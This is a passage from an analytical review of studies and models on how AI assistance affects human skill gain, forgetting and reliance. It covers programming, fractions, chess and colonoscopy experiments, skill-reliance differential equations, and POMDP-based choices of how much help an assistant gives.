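On these figures, someone with average ability and an average solo share improves by 0.67. The improvement is 0.79 if their solo share is one standard deviation higher, and 0.54 if it is one standard deviation lower. Starting ability matters far more. Someone who starts one standard deviation above average in ability improves by only 0.14, presumably because stronger solvers had less left to learn.

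The number of requests for help did not predict the outcome when Wu and colleagues used it in place of solo share. Its coefficient was 0.0004, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.124. A transition model that counted only requests would treat two people who each asked for help five times alike, even if one thought about every puzzle for three minutes before asking and the other asked immediately. This result supports Fan's distinction between the form of help and the share of the thinking that the person does.

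However, the link between solo share and learning may not be causal, because nobody assigned people a solo share. People who found the puzzles confusing or dull may have asked sooner and also learned less, the same selection bias that distorted the tutors' data on help. The interval only just excludes zero, and it includes zero (−0.017 to 0.245) once the model also accounts for the assigned price of help. Of the 124 people, 75 never asked for help, including 33 who had AI available. The solo share of all 75 is 1 by definition, so all the variation comes from the other 49. For people left out of the fitting, solo share predicted the last phase slightly better than requests did. It is a reasonable variable to put in a transition model, but the designer should expect to revise its coefficient.

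### Giving up on the next problem

Liu and colleagues measured effort as well as success. They recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked alone. The assistant already had each problem, and for fractions the solution too, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Both groups then received the same three problems without AI. A skip button was available throughout, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants could skip problems without losing pay.

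| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The gaps in skipping were 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42, and the 0.10 gap was not statistically significant.

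The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could pass that filter by copying. The filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second experiment replaced the filter with a pretest given before any help. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, so both groups lost help. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, and it was 7 points among people who had answered all three pretest questions correctly.

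Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so part of each gap comes from people not trying. If the AI group had skipped no more problems than the controls, and had solved every extra problem it tried, the gap would shrink by 9 of 17 points in the first experiment, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the third. Extra skipping explains at most about half of the effect. The rest comes from wrong answers, which could reflect careless attempts or missed practice. The control groups had already worked through a whole series of problems alone and, in the fraction experiments, had seen a correction after each mistake.

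Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. People who said they had used the AI mainly for direct answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on their own pretest, while the control group gained 1 point. But the pretest contained only one-step problems and the final test contained longer ones, so a lower score does not mean that they could do less than before.

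These direct-answer users, 61 percent of the AI group in the second experiment, account for most of the harm. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that hints are harmless. The 37 who said they had not used it solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, even though neither group had had any help. The difference in pretest scores was not significant, so the people who chose to go without AI must have differed in some other way, perhaps in determination.

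Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Quick answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle through a problem may also not learn that they can. The first effect could fade after a day without AI, while the second would last until the person succeeded at something difficult. The experiments tested people immediately, so they cannot distinguish the two. An assistant's model of the user would need to let effort change at a different rate from skill, probably a much faster one.

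### Learning less from new work

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the experiment closest to the example of the programmer's weekly bug, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

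The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). That is about 15 percent of the available points, though the paper reports 17 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in average time, but four people without AI failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished. Nobody knew Trio at the start, so the result is a clear case of skill not gained rather than skill lost. Low effort on the quiz could have contributed, since participants received a flat fee, and the study did not measure effort separately.

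The widest gap was on questions about finding errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and the group without AI also had more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by resolving such errors. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of errors.

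From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the assistant debug or check repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
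| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had code written, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People in both the first and last rows used code that the assistant had written, but their scores are 47 points apart. Six people are too few to establish the size of that difference, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Still, the type of help alone seems a poor guide to learning. Time spent was not a good guide either, since the people who had the assistant debug for them took longest and scored lowest. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so a log showing that a person typed every line would be weak evidence of what they learned.

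Yao found that, among competitive programmers who started after AI became common and reached a major university contest, those whose practice shifted more towards AI-like patterns tended to do better in contests without AI. These programmers had already been selected for real skill, so the association cannot show that AI helped them. It is still evidence against giving all AI use the same low learning rate.

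Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it is to measure unaided skill. In the first, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An assistant that offers to test its user's unaided skill normally has no such recordings.

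### On-demand help over twelve weeks

All these experiments lasted about an hour at most. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a twelve-week experiment that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran with more than 200 students from chess clubs. The students played training games against a chess program set to their level. At certain positions, all of them received an alert that a best move existed, without being told what it was, and feedback after they moved. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. Poulidis says in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that the button was the only difference between the groups.

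Students without the button for on-demand answers improved by 64 percent, and students with it by 30 percent. Both groups improved, so the students with the button again gained less skill rather than losing skill they had. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained in tests weeks after training ended, so a temporary drop in effort is an unlikely explanation. Adding on-demand answers to the alerts reduced learning, but the study had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether the alerts alone were better than no AI help.

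Some of the gap probably came from practising less. Students with the button played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would lower a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, and the remaining drop to 30 percent would have to come from learning less in each game. This simplifies, since players usually learn less from later games than from early ones. But help can evidently reduce both how much a person learns from each task and how many tasks they take on. A model that updates skill once per task would capture the drop in practice only if it also predicted how often the user will practise.

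The harm came mainly from requests on positions that were difficult for the student but still within reach. Asking for the best move in trivial positions, or in ones far beyond the student's ability, made little difference. Students chose when to press the button, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, but it fits a simple account in which people learn little from problems they can already solve or have no chance of solving, and so lose little by being given the answer. In item response theory terms, the learning a programmer loses when given a finished fix would depend on the gap θ − b between her ability and the difficulty of the bug. A single learning rate for finished fixes would overestimate the learning lost on a typing error and underestimate it on a lost update that she could have solved in twenty minutes.

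The button reduced learning at least as much for more skilled students as for beginners. The reduction was smaller for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less with the button than without it. Requests for help rose from about five a game to eleven over the twelve weeks of training.

In André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (2025), students learned about AI with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the students who had used ChatGPT were at a lasting disadvantage. But a delayed test alone cannot show whether students learned less or forgot faster, and a transition model has different parameters for the two.

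The other is a working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026). Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds that the full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18 to 24 percent, took about two years to appear. The researchers compared pupils who had started using AI with pupils who hadn't yet, and assumed that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption is doubtful if pupils turned to AI because they were starting to struggle. Pupils were learning new material throughout, so the fall in exam scores probably reflects mostly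 skills they did not gain, though the comparison cannot rule out forgetting or lower effort.

### Experts who already had the skill

To estimate deskilling, researchers need people who were skilled before AI arrived. The best-known example is from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

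Before AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. These doctors clearly had a skill to lose, unlike the programmers who were new to Trio.

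The study was observational, however, and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. The patients, season or workload may also have differed between the two periods. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal, and notes that the mechanism could be behavioural or organisational. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when there is no box, while still being as able as ever to recognise an adenoma. Lost skill and reduced effort or attention would both lower the detection rate, so the rate alone cannot show which occurred.

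A Norwegian trial adds a reason for doubt. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. The measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
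|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with at most 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain after AI almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few procedures in the last phase. The AI clearly helped these doctors while it was on, but like the Reading Tutor's help, it provided a good deal of scaffolding and showed little sign of teaching. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often at the end than at the start, and three found them more often.

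Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unassisted procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial was also too small to rule out a real decline, since its interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent.

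In the transition model, the forgetting rate F is therefore much less certain than the reduction in learning. If the whole Polish decline were lost skill, a few months of routine AI use could noticeably weaken an expert, and F would have to be large. If the decline was a lapse of attention that ends when AI use ends, F could be close to zero, and the decline would belong in the observation model, alongside effort. An assistant would have to start with a wide range for F and narrow it with unaided checks, some during regular AI use and some after a period without it.

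## Skill decay and growing reliance over repeated use

An assistant needs a rule for when forgetting happens, as well as a range for the forgetting rate F. Applying a fixed F at each opportunity works tolerably well in a tutor, where opportunities come minutes apart. But the programmer may encounter lost updates on two consecutive days and then not again for eight months, and a fixed F would assume the same chance of forgetting over both gaps.

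A weekly F, like the 3 percent in the earlier example of finished fixes, solves this. The chance that she still has the skill after t weeks without practice is then 0.97^t, which falls to one half after about 23 weeks and to 21 percent after a year. The same rule can be written with a half-life:

r = (1/2)^(t / t½)

Here t is the time since the last practice, t½ is the half-life, and r is the share that remains.

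Bijl (2024), in *Tracking Student Skills Real-Time Through a Continuous-Variable Dynamic Bayesian Network*, uses this formula slightly differently, multiplying the distance between a student's estimated chance of success and one half by r. With the one-year half-life that Bijl generally uses, an estimate of 0.90 falls to 0.70 after a year without practice, and an estimate of 0.20 rises to 0.35. The estimate moves because old results become less informative about the student's present skill. Since people don't get better at a skill by not practising it, the formula describes growing uncertainty about the student more than forgetting. An assistant would need to represent both forgetting and uncertainty, by lowering its estimate of an unpractised skill and widening the range around it.

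Bijl set the half-life to one year rather than fitting it to data. About 100 students used the system and found its estimates realistic, but Bijl has not compared its predictions with those of other tracers.

*Time-dependant Bayesian knowledge tracing* (Salomons and Scassellati, 2024) works on a much shorter timescale, updating its skill estimate repeatedly while a person builds an electronic circuit with a robot's help. The model has no forgetting, so it can't model decay over months. It instead accounts for the fact that someone who hasn't shown a skill may not have reached that part of the task yet. The designer sets the expected number of time-steps before a person attempts each skill, and the model gives little weight to not seeing the skill early on. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.50, guesses and slips each have a 10 percent chance, and people usually attempt the skill within 60 steps.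 If the person hasn't shown it by step 15, the estimate falls only to 0.44. If they still haven't shown it at step 60, it falls to 0.10, as in ordinary Bayesian tracing. The model also averages over several steps, because people take working parts off the board and put them back.

In a study of 37 people, participants showed an average of 5.8 of 17 circuit skills before the session and 9.7 after it. The study had no comparison group, so the gain may have come more from the robot's help and the practice than from the tracer. The idea would still suit an assistant that watches someone debug, because ten minutes without a fix is weak evidence of the person's skill.

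### A memory term that made predictions worse

Human forgetting is more complicated than a single half-life, so a richer account of memory might predict better. Kadir (2026) tested one such account in *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny*. Standard Bayesian tracing uses only the current estimate of a student's skill. Frac-BKT also uses up to ten earlier changes in that estimate, with weights that shrink slowly as the changes get older. A parameter α sets the weights. At α = 0.5, the latest three changes have weights of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, and at α = 1 all the weights are zero.

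Kadir trained the model on ASSISTments data from 1,694 students and tested it on the last tenth of each student's answers for each skill. The important comparison was with an otherwise identical model without the memory term. These are some of the AUCs:

| Model | All test answers | After a gap of 30 minutes or more | After a gap of 14 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frac-BKT | 0.586 | 0.564 | 0.567 |
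| Frac-BKT without the memory term | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.576 |
| Plain Bayesian tracing | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.526 |
| Bayesian tracing with elapsed time | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.522 |
| Attention-based neural tracer | 0.628 | 0.631 | 0.631 |

The memory term made predictions worse after long gaps, where it should have helped most. The difference of 0.009 is small, but it had the same sign in all five training runs, and its confidence interval excluded zero. Adding elapsed time to plain Bayesian tracing did not help either. Frac-BKT did beat the plain model, but apparently for other reasons. An earlier version of Frac-BKT did not use each answer to update later estimates, and correcting this raised its overall AUC by 0.047.

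This result doesn't rule out forgetting, because the version without the memory term still included decay and still used the time between answers. Only 6 percent of the test answers came after a gap of 14 days or more, and decay rates are hard to recover from ordinary logs. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a parameter measures memory just because its designer named it after memory. Without the matched comparison, readers could easily have mistaken Frac-BKT's advantage over plain tracing for evidence that its account of memory was right. For an assistant, a single forgetting rate with a realistic range of uncertainty seems a better starting point than a more elaborate law of forgetting.

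### Two equations for skill and reliance

All of these models take the amount of practice as given. With an AI assistant, practice depends on *reliance*, the share of tasks the user hands to the AI. Reliance may in turn depend on skill. A programmer who has become slow at finding lost updates has more reason to ask the AI for the fix, and then she practises even less.

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi describe this loop with two equations:

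dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the user's skill at one kind of task, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that her unaided work is as good as possible.
- p is her reliance, from 0 (she does everything herself) to 1 (she hands over everything).
- θₐ is the AI's skill on the same scale.
- Δ is the strength of decay from delegated tasks compared with learning from unaided ones.
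- κ is how fast reliance adjusts compared with skill.
- dθ/dt and dp/dt are the rates at which skill and reliance change over time t, in arbitrary units.

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the learning from tasks she does alone, which is larger when she has more errors to learn from. Δpθ is the decay from tasks she hands over. The reliance equation compares the expected loss of her own work, (1 − θ)², with that of the AI's work, (1 − θₐ)². If hers is larger, she hands over more tasks. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1 and slow their changes near those limits.

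If reliance never changes, only the skill equation matters, and skill settles where learning and decay balance:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Huang and Vishnoi's default of Δ = 2, a reliance of 0.3 leads to an eventual skill of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. A reliance of 0.1 leads to 0.82, and 0.5 leads to 0.33. Everyone with the same reliance ends up at the same skill, whether they began as beginners or experts.

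That changes when reliance can adapt. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, the default. A user at 0.54 outperforms it, so she hands over less work, practises more and improves further. A user at 0.45 does worse than the AI, so she hands over more. The two stable outcomes are now skill 1 with no reliance and skill 0 with full reliance. The boundary between the starting points that lead to each passes through skill 0.5 and reliance 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33. Neither quantity changes at that point, but a small push in almost any direction sends the user towards one of the two outcomes. The boundary slopes upward, so a more skilled user can start out handing over more work and still reach skill 1.

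With κ at its default of 3, the boundary for a user with a starting skill of 0.4 lies at a reliance of about 0.24. In a numerical solution of the equations, a user who starts at this skill with a reliance of 0.20 relies on the AI slightly more at first. Then her skill overtakes the AI's, her reliance falls, and she ends up working alone. A user who starts at the same skill with a reliance of 0.30 also improves for a while, to a skill of about 0.43. But by then she hands over about 40 percent of her tasks and practises too little to keep what she has learned, so her skill falls towards 0.

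### Why a better AI can leave users worse off

A more capable AI outperforms more users, so reliance grows over a wider range of skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundary passes through a skill of 0.8 and a reliance of only 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6), or 0.11. Because the boundary slopes upward, anyone less skilled than the AI must keep her reliance at or below 0.11 to avoid the low-skill outcome. A user with a skill of 0.6 who hands over a fifth of her tasks avoids that outcome with the weaker AI, which she outperforms, but eventually loses all her skill with the stronger one.

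Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more skilled AI never shrinks the low-skill region, and that the safe level of reliance approaches zero as the AI approaches perfection. For tasks where an AI outperforms nearly everyone, the model leaves almost no safe level of reliance, which seems too strong. Chess players still practise, although programs have beaten the best of them for decades, because they enjoy the game and have to play tournaments without help. The reliance equation leaves out such reasons to practise.

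In the model, early gains can also hide later losses. The user who starts with a skill of 0.4 and a reliance of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.36 on her own work, and the AI's is 0.25, so her average is about 0.33. An identical user without AI starts at 0.36 but practises on every task, and after about a quarter of a time unit her work is better than the AI user's. The AI user's skill and the quality of her work keep rising for more than six times as long as that, so anyone who compared her only with her earlier self would see steady progress.

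Huang and Vishnoi prove that every user who starts below the AI's skill at some point starts doing worse than she would have without AI. The gap eventually closes if she is in the high-skill region, but in the low-skill region it persists and her work ends up only as good as the AI's. As with the answer button in the chess experiment, only a comparison group would show how much learning she had missed.

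### How much depends on the assumptions

The default decay strength of 2 has a large effect on these numbers. Its meaning is clearer in terms of the learning and forgetting probabilities of Bayesian tracing. Suppose that each task a user does alone has a probability T of teaching her a skill she lacks, and each task she hands over has a probability F of costing her a skill she has. The chance that she has the skill then settles at:

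(1 − p)T / [(1 − p)T + pF]

This is the same formula as the one for fixed reliance, with Δ equal to F / T. Under the default, handing over a task is therefore twice as likely to destroy a skill as doing one alone is to create it. If T were 20 percent and F were 3 percent, Δ would be 0.15. Skill at a reliance of 0.3 would settle at 0.94 instead of 0.54, and the boundary would pass through a reliance of 0.87 instead of 0.33. Users could then hand over most of their work without sliding towards lower skill and heavier reliance. The studies of doctors don't rule out an F close to zero, so it is unclear which value of Δ is closer to the truth.

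Decay in the model also depends on the share of tasks the user delegates, regardless of how many she still does herself. A programmer who fixes seven bugs a week herself and delegates three settles at the same skill level as one who fixes seven a year and delegates three. But with a half-life of several months, fixing seven bugs a week would surely be enough to maintain the skill.

The fall to zero skill is also an assumption. Huang and Vishnoi include in their general equations a default skill to which an unpractised person returns, and set it to 0 for their main results. Raising it to 0.3 moves the boundary's crossing point from a reliance of 0.33 to 0.56. The equations also assume that everyone who works alone eventually reaches a skill of 1. This requires feedback on the user's own work, which a student gets from a teacher. A programmer whose repair fails only once a month may not find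 out, so the comparison between working with AI and working alone probably favours working alone too much.

In the main version, handing over a task teaches the user nothing. Huang and Vishnoi also analyse a variant in which she learns from the AI's output. For delegated tasks, it adds a pull towards the AI's skill, β(θₐ − θ), where β is the strength of this learning. The low-skill outcome then rises from 0 to:

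βθₐ / (β + Δ)

With the AI's skill at 0.5 and Δ at 2, this is 0.17 if β is 1 and 0.25 if β is 2. With an AI of skill 0.9 and β at 2, it is 0.45. A better AI therefore leaves its fully reliant users with more skill in this variant, but there are still two outcomes. Oddly, the variant also pulls users who are better than the AI down towards its level. That might happen to an expert who picks up bad habits from mediocre code, but reading such code could equally remind her what to avoid. A single β is also too simple, because Shen and Tamkin's participants learned much more when they asked for explanations than when they only delegated.

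The evidence on the reliance equation is mixed. In the chess experiment, requests for help more than doubled over twelve weeks, which fits the idea that people turn increasingly to a stronger player. But Jin and colleagues found that students relied on a chatbot in much the same ways whether or not they already had the relevant knowledge. If reliance depends mainly on habit or deadlines, a drop in skill may not increase it, so the feedback loop that produces two outcomes is weaker. Users' perceptions of the AI could strengthen the loop. In another variant of the model, users act on their own estimate of the AI's skill, and those who overestimate it are more likely to end up in the low-skill region.

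Huang and Vishnoi say that they intend the model to describe qualitative behaviour and have not calibrated it to people. They explain how to estimate its parameters from repeated tasks, using unaided checks on randomly chosen tasks, but they demonstrate the method on invented data. They also give three predictions whose failure would count against the model: users on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should drift apart over time, delaying access to AI should move some users from the low-skill to the high-skill outcome, and a stronger AI should lower the boundary. No one has tested these predictions.

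### One observed decline and one fitted rate

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, present a similar model and connect it to real data. Human capability H grows with practice and decays with delegation D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the learning rate and β is the forgetting rate, though β means something different in Huang and Vishnoi's variant. Setting ε to 0.01 allows very slow relearning from zero. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person, and other people's delegation adds social pressure.

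Park and colleagues obtained a separate forgetting rate for each of four domains:

| Domain | Decline | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

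The model reproduces all four declines because each rate was calculated from the decline it reproduces, using the formula β = −ln(1 − decline) / t. For colonoscopy, −ln(0.79) / 12 is about 0.02, and putting 0.02 back into the model returns a decline of 21 percent after 12 weeks. A decline of 5 percent or 90 percent would have fitted equally well, with a different rate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting to one time point leaves zero degrees of freedom, but they see value in the same equations fitting four different domains. This adds little support for the model, because almost any equation with an adjustable rate would fit them too.

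The existing data fit both a continuing decline and an early loss that then stops, but a second measurement could distinguish them. If β is 0.02 per week for colonoscopy and doctors go on relying on the AI as before, the decline should reach about 38 percent after 24 weeks and 64 percent after a year. If the loss happens early and then stops, it should still be 21 percent at both times.

Some of the declines also don't measure lost skill. The 17 percent in mathematics is the gap between students who had used GPT-4 and students who hadn't, so it may consist entirely of skill that the GPT-4 users never gained. Park and colleagues derived the 30 percent for GPS from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. For flying, 38 percent of pilots failed a test, and they treated this as a 38 percent loss of skill in the average pilot. The colonoscopy figure could reflect inattention. Park and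 colleagues describe the rates as spanning a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same units, the rate for colonoscopy is more than 40 times the rate for flying.

Park and colleagues also fitted the skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international school assessment, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters shared by all the countries, the equation accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation. This is a more serious test, since a three-parameter curve can fail to fit 102 points. But the analysis used national internet access as a proxy for delegation, and much else changed in schools over those two decades, as the researchers accept. Because it took delegation from outside data, it also could not test whether falling skill increases reliance.

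In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability collapsed once AI reached about 85 percent of full capability. People's average capability stayed above 0.80 while the AI's was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when the AI's was 0.85 and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. Requiring the simulated people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised their long-run capability from 0.16 to 0.31 when the AI's was 0.90. It makes sense that required practice preserves skill, but how much it preserves depends on rates that nobody has measured properly.

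### Reliance as a second state variable

Neither model can supply numbers for an assistant, but their common structure suggests that a skill estimate alone may not be enough to predict what will happen to a user. The two users with a skill of 0.4 would look identical in a learner model that tracked only skill, yet one ends up independent and the other loses the skill. To tell them apart, the assistant would also need to track reliance, preferably for each skill, since a programmer may hand over every concurrency bug and still write all her own database queries.

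Reliance is easier to observe than skill, because an assistant can count how often the programmer asks for a finished fix and how often she tries something first. The count may also give an earlier warning of skill loss than her unaided results do. In the worked case, her reliance rises from 0.30 to about 0.40 while her skill is still improving, so a system that waited for her unaided results to fall would react late. But rising reliance isn't always a problem, because she may just be busy or may have decided that the skill is no longer worth keeping. The count also leaves out bugs she fixed without opening the assistant, which makes her reliance look higher than it is, and bugs she took to another AI, which makes it look lower.

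The kind of help an assistant offers may also change reliance. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty to every delegated task, such as extra effort, affects reliance as making the AI less skilled would, but without making the delegated work worse. With an AI of skill 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 on their scale of expected loss would move the boundary back to where it lies for an AI of skill 0.5. That penalty is more than five times the AI's expected loss of 0.04, so a user would notice it and might well switch to an assistant without it.

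## Choosing how much to help when skill is part of the state

A penalty on every request for help treats a typing error the same as a bug the programmer could have learned from. An assistant that estimates her skill can instead decide each time how much to help, weighing the immediate fix against what she will be able to do alone later. This makes the choice a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks actions that change a state it cannot directly see.

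### The choice of help as a POMDP

In Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, a user's expertise is one of the hidden states that an assistant has to infer. For the programmer's bugs, the parts of the POMDP are:

- *States*: whether she has each skill. A fuller version adds her reliance and her effort.
- *Actions*: the levels of help, from none to a finished fix.
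- *Observations*: what she does next, such as whether her repair works and how long it takes.
- *Transition function*: the transition model, with separate learning and forgetting rates for each kind of help.
- *Observation function*: the observation model, which depends on the help as well as on her skill.
- *Reward* r: a number for how good each step is.
- *Discount factor* γ: a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for 60 percent of its value.

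The assistant works from a *belief*, which gives a probability to each possible state. For a single skill that she either has or lacks, the belief is one number, and knowledge tracing updates it. A *policy* assigns a level of help to every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The designer has to choose the reward and the discount factor, because a learner model supplies neither. A simple reward is:

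r = Q + wU

Q is 1 if today's task succeeds and 0 if it fails. U is the chance that the user could now do such a task alone, and someone has to set w, the weight on that ability. A designer can instead leave U out and count the results of tasks the user will later do alone. The user's skill then matters only as far as she will need it, so the designer has to forecast how often she will need it.

Other researchers have proposed rewards of the first kind. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses a POMDP to choose touch signals for people learning a movement task. Its reward combines the cost of the current movement with the value of the next skill state. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a reward for general-purpose agents. The reward adds task quality to the user's lasting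 gain in capability and subtracts risk, cost and harmful dependence, each with its own weight. If "dependence" includes lost skill, the formula counts that loss twice. Yang has not built or tested the system.

### Eight levels of help

A tutor for two university courses on data structures shows how finely a designer can divide the actions. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a ladder of eight levels. The examples in the last column are invented:

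| Level | What the tutor may do | For the lost update |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "These bugs are hard to catch." |
| H1 | Restate the problem | "One of two changes sometimes disappears." |
| H2 | Point to the relevant concept | A page on simultaneous writes |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "What does the second function read if it starts early?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words, without code | "Take the lock before reading the record." |
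| H5 | Work through a different problem | Two withdrawals from one bank account |
| H6 | Give an outline with the key lines blank | The save function without its locking lines |
| H7 | Show the full solution | Corrected code |

Ordinary program code, without a language model, sets the highest level of help allowed on each turn. It allows more help to students with low estimated mastery and less to those with high mastery, so that the stronger students do more of the work. A student who shows faulty code can get help up to level H4, except during an exam or under a restriction for bad conduct. Only an instructor can unlock level H7.

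Pisan's tutor follows this fixed rule without calculating how each level of help would affect the student's later skill. An everyday assistant would need that calculation more, since it can't keep H7 locked. The programmer is entitled to corrected code, so the assistant has to judge when less help would serve her better.

Srivastava and colleagues add a kind of action that changes what the person practises. A student racing driver may take a corner well from the usual line but struggle to recover after drifting wide, so the student learns most away from that line. The system weighs practice time there against safety and performance. A coding assistant could similarly write the routine parts of a repair and let the programmer decide where to place the lock.

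### A worked choice between an answer and a hint

The numbers here are invented. The assistant estimates a 0.4 chance that the programmer has the skill to repair a lost update, and it can give her the full answer or a fairly strong hint. With the answer, the repair works 95 percent of the time whether or not she has the skill. With the hint, it works 95 percent of the time if she has the skill and 60 percent if she lacks it, so the overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74. Giving the hint instead of the answer therefore lowers the chance of a successful repair today by 0.21.

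The full answer gives her a 0.02 chance of learning the skill if she lacks it and a 0.05 chance of losing it if she has it. For the hint, the chances are 0.20 and 0.01. Her estimated skill afterwards is:

- after the answer: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.392
- after the hint: 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.516

Suppose that on her own she repairs 90 percent of such bugs with the skill and 30 percent without it. Her chance of success on a later unaided bug is then:

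- after the answer: 0.392 × 0.9 + 0.608 × 0.3 = 0.535
- after the hint: 0.516 × 0.9 + 0.484 × 0.3 = 0.610

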